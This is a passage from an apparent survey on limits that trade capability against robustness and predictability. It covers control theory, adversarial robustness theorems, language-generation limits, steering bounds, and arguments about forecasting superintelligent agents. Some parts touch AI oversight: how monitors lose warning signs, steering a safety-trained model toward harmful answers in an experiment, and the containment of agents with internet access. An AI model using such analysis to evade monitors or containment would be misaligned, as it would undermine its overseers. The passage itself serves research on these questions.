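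These results need different assumptions. The basic entropy inequality needs only a delay of at least one step in the loop and a disturbance that is independent of the loop's starting state, so the plant can be nonlinear. The term for unstable poles requires a linear plant and a controller that stabilizes it, and the frequency version also requires an error whose statistics settle over time. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) extends Bode's formula to one class of nonlinear plants. All these versions apply to numerical signals with an additive disturbance. Like Bode's integral, they set a minimum total but not the height of the peak.

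### A learned controller that balances a pole

*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such limits predict how well learned controllers perform. In its simulations, a controller had to balance a one-metre pole on a cart by pushing the cart back and forth in front of a camera.

One of the two ways they made the task harder was to hide the top of the stick, leaving the highest visible point at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 metres. As in Leong and Doyle's analysis of stick balancing, looking at a lower point raises the smallest possible peak of $|T|$, the factor by which sensing errors move the stick. In discrete time, the peak is at least $|(pq-1)/(p-q)|$, where $p$ is the system's unstable pole and $q$ is the unstable zero created by looking lower.

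Second, they varied the sensing by giving the controller either the exact distance to the visible point or a neural network's estimate of it from images. The estimate's typical error was 0.03% of the range with a depth camera and 0.25% with an ordinary color camera.

Xu and colleagues compared a reinforcement learning controller with an H-infinity controller. The first was a neural network that learned by trial and error over up to 10,000 attempts, earning a point for each step the pole stayed up. For the second, they fitted a linear model to recorded data and computed a controller that minimizes the worst amplification at any frequency, allowing for errors in the model. A trial succeeded if the pole stayed up for 500 steps, or ten seconds.

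The table gives the success rates, along with the lower bounds that follow from the simulation's masses and lengths.

| Highest visible point | Smallest possible peak of $\lvert T\rvert$ | Reinforcement learning: exact / depth / color | H-infinity: exact / depth / color |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | about 1 | 100% / 100% / 58% | 76% / 66% / 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% / 99% / 1% | 57% / 41% / 31% |
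| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% / 69% / 0% | 26% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Both kinds of controller succeeded less often as the visible point dropped, and poorer sensing generally reduced success further. Poorer sensing also did more harm when the visible point was lower, which fits the theory, because $|T|$ multiplies sensing errors. Switching from exact measurements to a color camera lowered the reinforcement-learning controller's success rate by 42 percentage points when the whole pole was visible, and by 99 points when the top tenth was hidden.

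The theory predicted the direction of these changes but not their size. The reinforcement-learning controller went from complete success at 0.8 metres to complete failure at 0.7, while the bound rose only from 2.9 to 3.9. This happened even with exact measurements, which leave no sensing error to amplify. Xu and colleagues measured how long the pole stayed up, not $|T|$, so it is unclear how close the trained controllers came to the theoretical limit.

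Learning also slowed as the visible point dropped and the sensing worsened. Xu and colleagues suspect that in the harder versions only nearly optimal controllers earn useful rewards, so a controller that has just started learning gets little guidance. Each reinforcement-learning controller needed more than 500,000 steps of experience to reach its final performance. The H-infinity method needed fewer than 20,000 data points, though its final performance was usually worse.

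The H-infinity controllers held the pole steady when it started nearly upright and otherwise lost control of it almost at once. With camera images and a visible point at 0.9 metres, half the trials ended within 3 steps, while at least a quarter lasted all 500. An observer who knew the starting tilt could probably have forecast many of these results, although Xu and colleagues did not test this. If so, the less capable controller was in one sense quite predictable.

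### Classifiers, language models and agents

A cartpole has everything that the theorem requires, even when a neural network controls it. Other AI systems have only some of these parts.

| Part of the theorem | Image classifier | Language model answering once | Agent acting over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Coarse and fine detail in the image | No clear counterpart | Only if the agent regulates a number over time |
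| Feedback | None while classifying | Earlier words affect later ones, but nothing measures an error | The results of each action affect the next |
| Fixed total | None | None | A minimum error, in some tasks |
| Available bandwidth | None, though image resolution limits the range of frequencies | None | Loosely, how often the agent checks its work |

In an image, smooth shading is low-frequency and fine texture is high-frequency, so researchers can measure how much a classifier's accuracy falls when they add noise at each frequency. The classifier's answer doesn't change the image, so feedback doesn't produce the resulting curve, even though it may look like a sensitivity curve. With no loop, $L$ is zero, $S$ is 1 at every frequency, and Bode's integral is trivially zero.

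One could instead define sensitivity as the chance that noise changes the classifier's answer. Total sensitivity across frequencies would then not be fixed, because a classifier that gives every image the same label has zero sensitivity at every frequency. Such a classifier is useless, so there may still be a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, but proving it would require a different theorem.

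A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. This is a loop, but it doesn't compare the text with a desired text and feed back the difference. Tokens also aren't quantities, so a sum like $z_k+d_k$ is meaningless for them. Most of the variation between runs comes from random sampling, which, unlike a physical disturbance such as wind, can be switched off, because a developer can make the model always choose the most likely token.

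An agent that acts over many steps comes closest to fitting the theorem, because it observes the results of its actions and can correct its mistakes. Suppose an agent orders stock for a warehouse every day, and each day's demand subtracts from the stock level. If customers don't react to the agent's orders, the entropy bound applies. However capable the agent is, its typical error can't fall below a minimum set by the part of demand that nobody can predict from earlier sales. Outside information, such as a weather forecast, would lower that minimum, just as advance notice of gusts would.

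An agent that repairs software is quite different from a controller that balances a stick. A missing file is not a number added to the agent's last action. The agent can also pause, try a change on a copy and undo it, while the controller has to act before the stick falls. The repair also ends, but Bode's integral describes a loop that runs indefinitely.

An agent still has a rough counterpart to an unstable pole, because its early mistakes become harder to fix once later work builds on them. Checking more often helps, much as more bandwidth helps an aircraft. But the analogy doesn't provide any quantity that stays fixed as the agent improves.

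### Rejecting disturbances and forecasting behavior

Even where the theorem applies, it limits how well a system rejects disturbances, which is different from how well an observer can predict its behavior. An aircraft with a high sensitivity peak is fragile, but an engineer with a good model can calculate its response to any given gust. A controller that adds small random movements to its actions may handle gusts well, even though nobody can predict its exact next move.

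The entropy argument makes this difference precise. Suppose a deterministic controller acts on a stable plant, and an observer knows how both work and what has happened so far. By the second step of the proof, the observer is exactly as uncertain about the next error as about the next disturbance, however good the controller is. In this setting the observer's uncertainty is conserved, but it doesn't trade off against capability.

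For example, suppose the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 and no pattern over time. A poor controller might leave errors with a standard deviation of 10, while the best possible one leaves errors with a standard deviation of 1. In both cases, the observer's best forecast of the next error is off by 1 (root mean square). The observer can therefore foresee 99% of the variance in the poor controller's errors but none of the variance in the best controller's.

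*Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) proves a general form of this result. If the disturbance's statistics stabilize, a controller reaches the bound in the long run only if its remaining errors have no pattern over time. Better control therefore removes the part of the error that an observer could have predicted. A monitor that looks for warning signs in past errors would find fewer of them, even though the errors would be smaller and forecasts of them would miss by no more than before.

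### "Robust yet fragile"

John Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson proposed a looser idea that doesn't require feedback. *Highly optimized tolerance* studies systems that evolution or engineers have optimized to perform well in an uncertain environment. Their second paper with the same main title (2000) describes such systems as efficient and robust to the uncertainties that the design allows for, but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. The sizes of their failures tend to follow a power law, so very large failures are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

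One of their models is a grid of occupied and empty cells, which can be pictured as a forest. A spark burns the whole connected patch of trees it lands on. Empty cells can act as firebreaks, but each one takes the place of a tree. The best design puts firebreaks close together where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken patches where sparks are rare. It loses few trees on average, but a spark that lands somewhere unexpected can burn one of the large patches.

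As a simpler example, suppose a forest has a dry half, where the designer expects 90% of fires to start, and a wet half. A fire burns an area of $1/r$, where $r$ is the share of the firebreaks in the half where it starts. The average burned area is smallest when the shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, which puts 75% of the firebreaks in the dry half.

| Layout | Share of firebreaks in the dry half | Average loss if the forecast is right | Average loss if 90% of fires start in the wet half |
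|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lowest average loss | 75% | 1.60 | 3.73 |
| Lowest average squared loss | 68% | 1.64 | 2.92 |

The optimized layout does 20% better than the even one if the forecast is right and 87% worse if the forecast is backwards. It is still the better choice if the forecast is moderately wrong, as long as more than 75% of fires start in the dry half.

Much of the fragility comes from what the designer chose to minimize. The layout in the last row minimizes the average squared loss, which penalizes large fires more heavily. This raises the expected loss by only 2.5% but cuts the loss under the backwards forecast by 22%. Physicists have studied risk-averse versions of the model, called "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. Doubling the number of firebreaks would also halve every loss in the table. The optimized layout would then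 do better under the backwards forecast (1.87) than the even layout does with the current number. The example therefore shows a tradeoff at fixed resources rather than a conservation law.

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, extend the idea to biology and technology in general. They argue that complexity in highly evolved systems exists mainly to make them robust, but can itself create new fragility. They also acknowledge that theories of complex systems sometimes contradict each other. One rival theory, self-organized criticality, explains power laws without design, so a power law in a system's failures does not show that optimization is the cause.

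In AI, training data corresponds to the fire forecast, so the idea suggests that a model will be fragile in situations its training data rarely covers. But developers may make a model more capable by optimizing it harder for the same situations, which could make it more fragile, or by training it on a wider range of situations, which should make it less fragile. The forest model doesn't show which effect is larger. Fragility also isn't the same as unpredictability, since a forester with a map of the firebreaks knows where a fire would do the most damage.

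### The case for control theory in alignment

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier objects that much alignment research reports how particular models behaved, which makes the results hard to generalize or turn into guarantees, and that researchers lack a common way to describe how safeguards interact. Perrier therefore proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware through training and model behavior to society, with quantities to measure and adjust at each layer.

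A toy model shows how this might work for two of the layers. Training changes a model's weights $w_t$ (the numbers that determine its behavior), and a score $y_t$, such as a measure of toxic language, depends on them:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-u_t+\xi_t,\qquad y_t=c^{\top}w_t+v_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the update the developer chooses, $c$ is a known list of coefficients, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. Standard methods can then calculate the updates that best keep the score near its target.

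The waterbed effect applies to this model. Suppose the target is zero, $\xi_t$ is negligible, and the developer corrects the whole measured score at every update. The next score is $v_{t+1}-v_t$, so a constant disturbance disappears, but one that changes sign at every update doubles in size.

A similar result in a real language model would depend on assumptions that Perrier doesn't prove. The score would have to be a roughly linear function of billions of weights, researchers would have to know the coefficients, and a single number would have to capture the relevant behavior. Perrier calls the example a toy model and argues that even where a layer is hard to formalize, control theory can help estimate how much control developers have.

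To manage the training and behavior layers together, Perrier suggests LQG control, which would not guarantee robustness either, as Doyle's counterexample shows.

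## Theorems on robust classification and language generation

Researchers have also proved tradeoffs for image classifiers and text generators, although Bode's integral doesn't apply to them. The tradeoff is between accuracy and robustness for classifiers, and between validity and breadth for generators. Breadth is how much of the set of valid outputs a generator can produce.

### Many weak clues

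Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. A classifier's standard accuracy is its share of correct answers on unaltered inputs. Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which it stays correct under every change an adversary could make within a set limit. The limit, $\epsilon$, usually caps the change to each number in the input, such as a pixel's brightness.

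The main defense is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the worst allowed changes to the training inputs and trains the model to resist them. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that for some data no training method can avoid this drop.

In their construction, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ depending on the label. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is more accurate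 than one that uses only the strong feature.

An adversary who can change each number by 0.06 can move the center of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The average then gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and $\epsilon$ is at least $2\eta$, any classifier with a standard error of at most $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

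$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$, this upper bound on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The reason lies in inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1. Unaltered inputs labeled −1 look like this when their strong feature is misleading, which happens 5% of the time. Attacked inputs labeled +1 look like this when their strong feature is correct, which happens 95% of the time. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, so a classifier can't tell the two groups apart. Answering −1 is right for the unaltered inputs and wrong for the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common, so each percentage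 point of standard accuracy gained this way lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

More training data wouldn't help, because even a classifier built from the exact probabilities can't separate identical inputs. The theorem requires an attack that can make one class look like the other and a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier using it alone would be perfect on both measures.

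The averaging classifier is less robust, but in one sense it is more predictable. An observer who knows only whether an attack took place can forecast its results almost perfectly, because it is nearly always right without an attack and nearly always wrong with one. The robust classifier has a 5% chance of error either way, so the same observer's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.0475, compared with 0.0013 for the averaging classifier.

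### Separated classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real images lack the overlap that this construction depends on. They call data "$r$-separated" if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and prove that for such data there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size $r$.

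Their classifier measures the distance from an input to each class, divides it by $r$, and chooses the class with the smallest result. For an unaltered input, the result is 0 for the true class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each result by less than 1, so the true class's result stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier is also smooth because the distances change gradually.

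Yang and colleagues then checked four image datasets. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit $\epsilon$ | Separation needed ($2\epsilon$) | Smallest separation in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
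| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure excludes three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images. Tsipras and colleagues' data are not separated in this way because they come from bell curves, whose endless tails overlap.

The measurements cover only the images in these datasets, not every image a classifier might be given. The proof also assumes that the classifier can measure the distance to every possible member of each class. A real learner has only a sample, and using distances to sampled images is close to nearest-neighbor classification. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearest-neighbor classification gets only about 35%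 of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right.

In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods generalized poorly. On CIFAR-10, one method reached 98.9% accuracy on its training images but 84.5% on new ones. In several cases, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved both standard accuracy and accuracy under attack. On SVHN, it raised one method's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. In these cases, the models without dropout were therefore not on the frontier, though a standard model still reached 96.7% on unaltered images.

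### A robust classifier can exist but be hard to learn

Prach and Lampert (2024) prove in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the amount of data needed to learn a robust classifier can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when an accurate one is easy to learn. Each of their inputs has many large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches that label.

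A learner that reads the tiny feature is always right, but an adversary can erase that feature. A robust classifier must instead use the rule that assigns a label to each combination of large features, and knowing the label of one combination doesn't help a learner guess the label of another. With 16 large features there are 65,536 combinations. A learner with 1,000 examples has seen at most 1.5% of them and must guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average over all possible rules. Because these data are separated, the perfect classifier of Yang and colleagues exists, but the learner has too little information to find it.

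CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, which left about 2% of the variation. A standard network still classified about 85% of test images correctly, using signals too small for a robust classifier to rely on. They also found that doubling the training data raised robust accuracy by about five percentage points, while more computing power alone helped much less.

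### Size and smoothness

A robust classifier may also need more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study models that fit noisy training data so closely that they memorize some of the noise. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. With $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each and $p$ parameters, the law is roughly

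$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data at all, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. Quadrupling the parameters halves the lowest possible $L$. The argument for labels of +1 and −1, leaving out constants and logarithms, is:

1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all random points. This property is called isoperimetry. The chance that a particular function fits $n$ random examples with both labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
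2. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent about $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions.
3. One of these functions is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The law gives only a minimum size, so a large model can still be fragile. It also depends on the noise assumption, and Bubeck and Sellke note that it would not apply if a developer stopped training once the error fell to the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough.

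Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They guessed that the images vary in 15 to 150 dimensions rather than the full 784, in which case a robust model would need one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robust models then had. They called these comparisons highly speculative.

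The law concerns fit to the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) establishes one link. A smooth model that has memorized noise keeps a low error under attack on its training data but not on new data, so its robust training error is misleadingly low. For arbitrary distributions, the paper's lower bound on $L$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/d}$. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 3,072 numbers per image, $n^{1/d}$ is only about 1.004, so the bound is weak for images.

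### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with standard models. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the same model | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
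| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. Some of the gap between robust and standard models comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar architecture, the average gap in standard accuracy fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model beat its standard counterpart by 0.4 points, though the counterpart used an older training recipe.

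Developers have also found new compromises between accuracy and robustness. Bai and colleagues mixed the outputs of a standard and a robust classifier, with a third network adjusting the mixture for each image. On CIFAR-100, the combined system had 38.7% robust accuracy and 85.2% accuracy on unaltered images, ten points higher than any robust model then on the leaderboard. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the tradeoff as hard to handle.

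Part of the remaining gap may come from the test itself. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. In a small study, it estimated that people would also get about 90%, because around a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. So even when the images in a dataset are far apart, an altered image may no longer belong to its original class. Reaching the human level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of that period's leading chips.

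### Generating valid and varied text

A text generator could avoid every error by repeating one safe sentence, so the harder problem is to combine validity with breadth. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan modeled this problem as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, which could represent true statements or working programs. An adversary secretly chooses a language from a known list and reveals its strings one by one. After each string, the generator must produce a new one. It "generates in the limit" if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the chosen language.

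For example, let the strings be positive whole numbers. Language $L_j$ contains every power of ten and every number up to $j$, and $L_\infty$ contains all positive whole numbers. Suppose the adversary has revealed 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. The language could be $L_5$, any later $L_j$, or $L_\infty$. A generator that continues with 10,000, 100,000 and further powers of ten is correct in every case, but if the language is $L_\infty$, it leaves out almost all of the language. A generator that outputs 7 is correct if the language is $L_\infty$ but wrong if it is $L_5$.

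Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that valid generation in the limit is possible for every list of languages, even an infinite one. Their algorithm gave up breadth, and they asked whether any algorithm could achieve both validity and breadth. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that, for most lists, no generator in a large class can achieve both. The class includes generators that produce text one token at a time, and the result also holds when the examples arrive at random.

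The proof uses the older problem of identifying the language from examples. If a generator could produce every unseen valid string and nothing else, its possible outputs and the examples would together make up exactly the language. Anyone could then use the generator to identify the language, which is impossible for most lists.

In the number example, the adversary reveals members of $L_5$ until the generator can produce exactly the rest of $L_5$. A generator with both properties must eventually reach this point, because the language could be $L_5$. The adversary then reveals 6 and does the same with $L_6$, then reveals 7, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the language is $L_\infty$, but the generator keeps returning to sets that omit nearly all of it.

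Under these strict definitions, a model fails breadth if it omits even one valid string, and fails validity if it can produce even one invalid string, however unlikely that string is. An ordinary language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so it fails validity even if its errors are extremely rare.

Negative examples, which are strings marked as invalid, remove the impossibility. The generator can use the first language on the list that fits all the marked examples so far. A wrong language differs from the right one on at least one string, and the generator discards it when that string appears with its mark. After finitely many steps, the generator reaches the right language and stays there. In the number example, learning that 6 is invalid rules out $L_\infty$ and every $L_j$ from $L_6$ on. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback on a model's bad outputs could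 reduce its errors without making it repetitive. However, the guarantee assumes that every string eventually appears with a mark, which human feedback can't provide.

### What rare errors buy

Kleinberg and Wei avoid the conflict differently, by relaxing breadth. They rank strings by preference, for example by simplicity or plausibility, and measure what share of the highest-ranked valid strings the generator eventually produces. A generator that stops making errors can reach one half, and no generator can guarantee more because the adversary can reveal the other half first.

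*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds a deadline for each string, and the generator gets credit only for strings it produces in time. For some lists of languages, if a generator eventually stops making errors, the share of the language it gets credit for may fall to zero, however generous the deadlines.

In the number example, the adversary can reveal only members of $L_5$ until the deadlines for millions of other numbers have passed. A generator that has stopped making errors for $L_5$ produces almost none of those numbers in time. The adversary then reveals 6 and does the same with $L_6$.

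Ganju and colleagues show that allowing rare errors solves this problem. The generator gambles on a number such as 7, but less and less often. If deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank, it can again produce half of the language in time while its error rate approaches zero. The rate can't fall too quickly, though. If the string ranked $i$ is due by step $i^2$, the rate must shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of outputs so far. At that borderline rate, a generator would make about 100 errors in its first 10,000 outputs and 1,000 in its first million. If deadlines grow only in proportion to rank, a vanishing error rate isn't enough, because gambles must remain a fixed share of the output.

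Requiring no errors after some point therefore sacrifices much more breadth than allowing an error rate that approaches zero. These are worst-case results against an adversary who chooses the order of the examples, so they don't determine how much breadth a model loses when it learns from ordinary text.

### Steering a language model

Developers can also change a trained language model's behavior while it runs. At each layer, the model represents the text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In steering, a developer adds another vector to it, often one found by comparing the model's representations of wanted and unwanted answers. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on how much steering improves alignment and how much it reduces helpfulness.

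They score behavior by $B$, the probability of a wanted answer minus that of an unwanted one. Helpfulness, $P$, is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If $r$ is the size of the push and $B_0$ and $P_0$ are the values without steering, the bounds in simplified notation are

$$B\geq\tanh(ar+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0),\qquad P\leq\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,c\,(1+br^2)}.$$

The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the model, and $b$ and $c$ also depend on the question. For small pushes, unless $B_0$ is close to −1, the first bound rises in proportion to $r$, while the second falls in proportion to $r^2$.

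The benefit is linear because the added vector separates wanted answers from unwanted ones, so a larger push shifts the model's preference steadily toward the wanted ones. For an unrelated question, Wolf and colleagues assume that the push changes the scores of possible answers at random. Raising a wrong answer's score by $x$ multiplies its weight by $e^x$, and lowering it by $x$ multiplies the weight by $e^{-x}$. The average of these two factors is about $1+x^2/2$, so the linear effects cancel, but the total weight of wrong answers grows with the square of the push.

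With illustrative values of $a=1$, $b=0.5$, $c=1$, $B_0=0$ and $P_0=0.9$, the bounds are:

| Size of push | Behavior score is at least | Helpfulness is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% |

The first half-unit of push raises the behavior score by 0.46 and lowers helpfulness by about one point. Increasing the push from 2 to 4 units raises the score by only 0.04 and lowers helpfulness by 25 points. Halving a small push halves the gain in score but cuts the loss of helpfulness to a quarter, so small pushes raise the score more for each point of helpfulness lost.

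The helpfulness bound is an upper limit, so it can't by itself guarantee that a small push reduces helpfulness only slightly. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested the predictions by steering a model without safety training toward harmless and non-racist answers, and a safety-trained model toward harmful and racist ones. They also measured how well the steered models answered factual questions and wrote code. Behavior and helpfulness both changed roughly as the theory predicts. The cancellation might fail when the question is related to the behavior, such as a chemistry question put to a model steered away from harmful answers. Helpfulness could then fall linearly too.

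### Limits from design, resources and data

The generation theorems come closest to applying to every design. For the lists of languages they cover, no architecture, amount of computing power or number of valid examples is enough. The generator needs negative examples or a weaker goal, such as one that allows rare errors.

More parameters loosen the limit set by the law of robustness, and more training data loosen the one in Prach and Lampert's result. Neither result shows that a robust classifier with enough parameters and data must be less accurate.

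The limit that Tsipras and colleagues prove depends on the data. It holds for every classifier when small changes to an input can make one class look like another, and disappears when the classes are far enough apart. The steering bounds apply to a single method, so another way of changing the model's behavior might reduce its capability less.

None of these theorems fixes a total, as Bode's integral does. The closest to a fixed ratio is the loss of 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy gained, and that number depends on how reliable the strong feature is assumed to be. In image classification, dropout improved both kinds of accuracy and additional data kept raising robust accuracy, which suggests that the tradeoff comes more from limited resources and training methods than from an unavoidable conflict.

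## Theorems and arguments on forecasting a more capable agent

Some writers argue that no observer can forecast an agent much more capable than themselves. If they are right, capability and predictability conflict however the agent is designed, because the limit is the observer's own ability. The best-known version of the argument is a few sentences long and does not fully support its conclusion.

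### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that people can't precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
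3. The person would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof reaches a contradiction only if the observer can predict every decision. A chess novice can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal, without being a grandmaster. Similarly, the proof doesn't rule out an observer who predicts 90% or even 99% of a superintelligence's decisions and misses only the ones that require its intelligence.

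The step from predicting to deciding also depends on how the person predicts. Someone with a second copy of a deterministic chess engine can learn every move in advance by running the copy first. The person and the copy together play as well as the engine, but the person is no smarter than before. So the argument limits unaided prediction. (Running a copy is a poor safety check, though, if the copy is as dangerous as the original.)

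A more capable agent isn't necessarily better at every question. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a constructed position in which White has extra pieces but can't use them to win. A person can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player, rates White as clearly winning until its search nears the draw that the rules impose after fifty moves without progress.

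Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the intermediate steps. He also suggests, as a heuristic, that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That relationship would be a real tradeoff between capability and predictability, but he doesn't derive it.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

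The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the original account of this difference between actions and outcomes in 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would guess the same move for both. His belief is instead a prediction that the game will end in a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn but can be confident of arriving. The visitor only has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the city.

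Predicting an engine's moves can be much harder than predicting whether it will win. If an observer has an independent 50% chance of guessing each move correctly, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion. The same observer can be almost certain that the engine will beat a novice.

Yudkowsky also imagines writing down his own probabilities for Kasparov's move in every position, and having a computer pick its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any position, he would then make the same forecast for the computer's move as for Kasparov's. Yet he would expect to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov, because the computer sometimes makes a terrible move by chance, while Kasparov makes a surprising move only when he has a good reason. His forecast of the winner therefore comes from knowing that Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win, and can't come from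 his forecasts of single moves.

A system doesn't need much intelligence for its outcomes to be easier to predict than its actions. A thermostat set to 20 degrees makes tomorrow's room temperature easy to forecast, but the times at which the heating switches on depend on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating keeps the temperature steady by responding to those disturbances, so in a system like this, unpredictable actions help make the outcome predictable.

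Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, makes the general claim that as a program becomes more intelligent, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the result. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its exact moves, but they knew that it would try to win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* applies the same reasoning to AIs acting in the real world, arguing that smarter AIs more reliably achieve whatever goal they are pursuing.

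The rules of chess define the players' goal, but in other settings an observer may have to guess an agent's goal. If the observer is 80% sure which goal the agent has, and the agent always achieves its goal, then the observer can be only about 80% sure of the outcome, and making the agent more competent can't raise that figure.

An observer can also rule out a class of actions. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice is confident because they know what the program is connected to, and would be much less confident about an agent with internet access.

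### What Rice's theorem rules out

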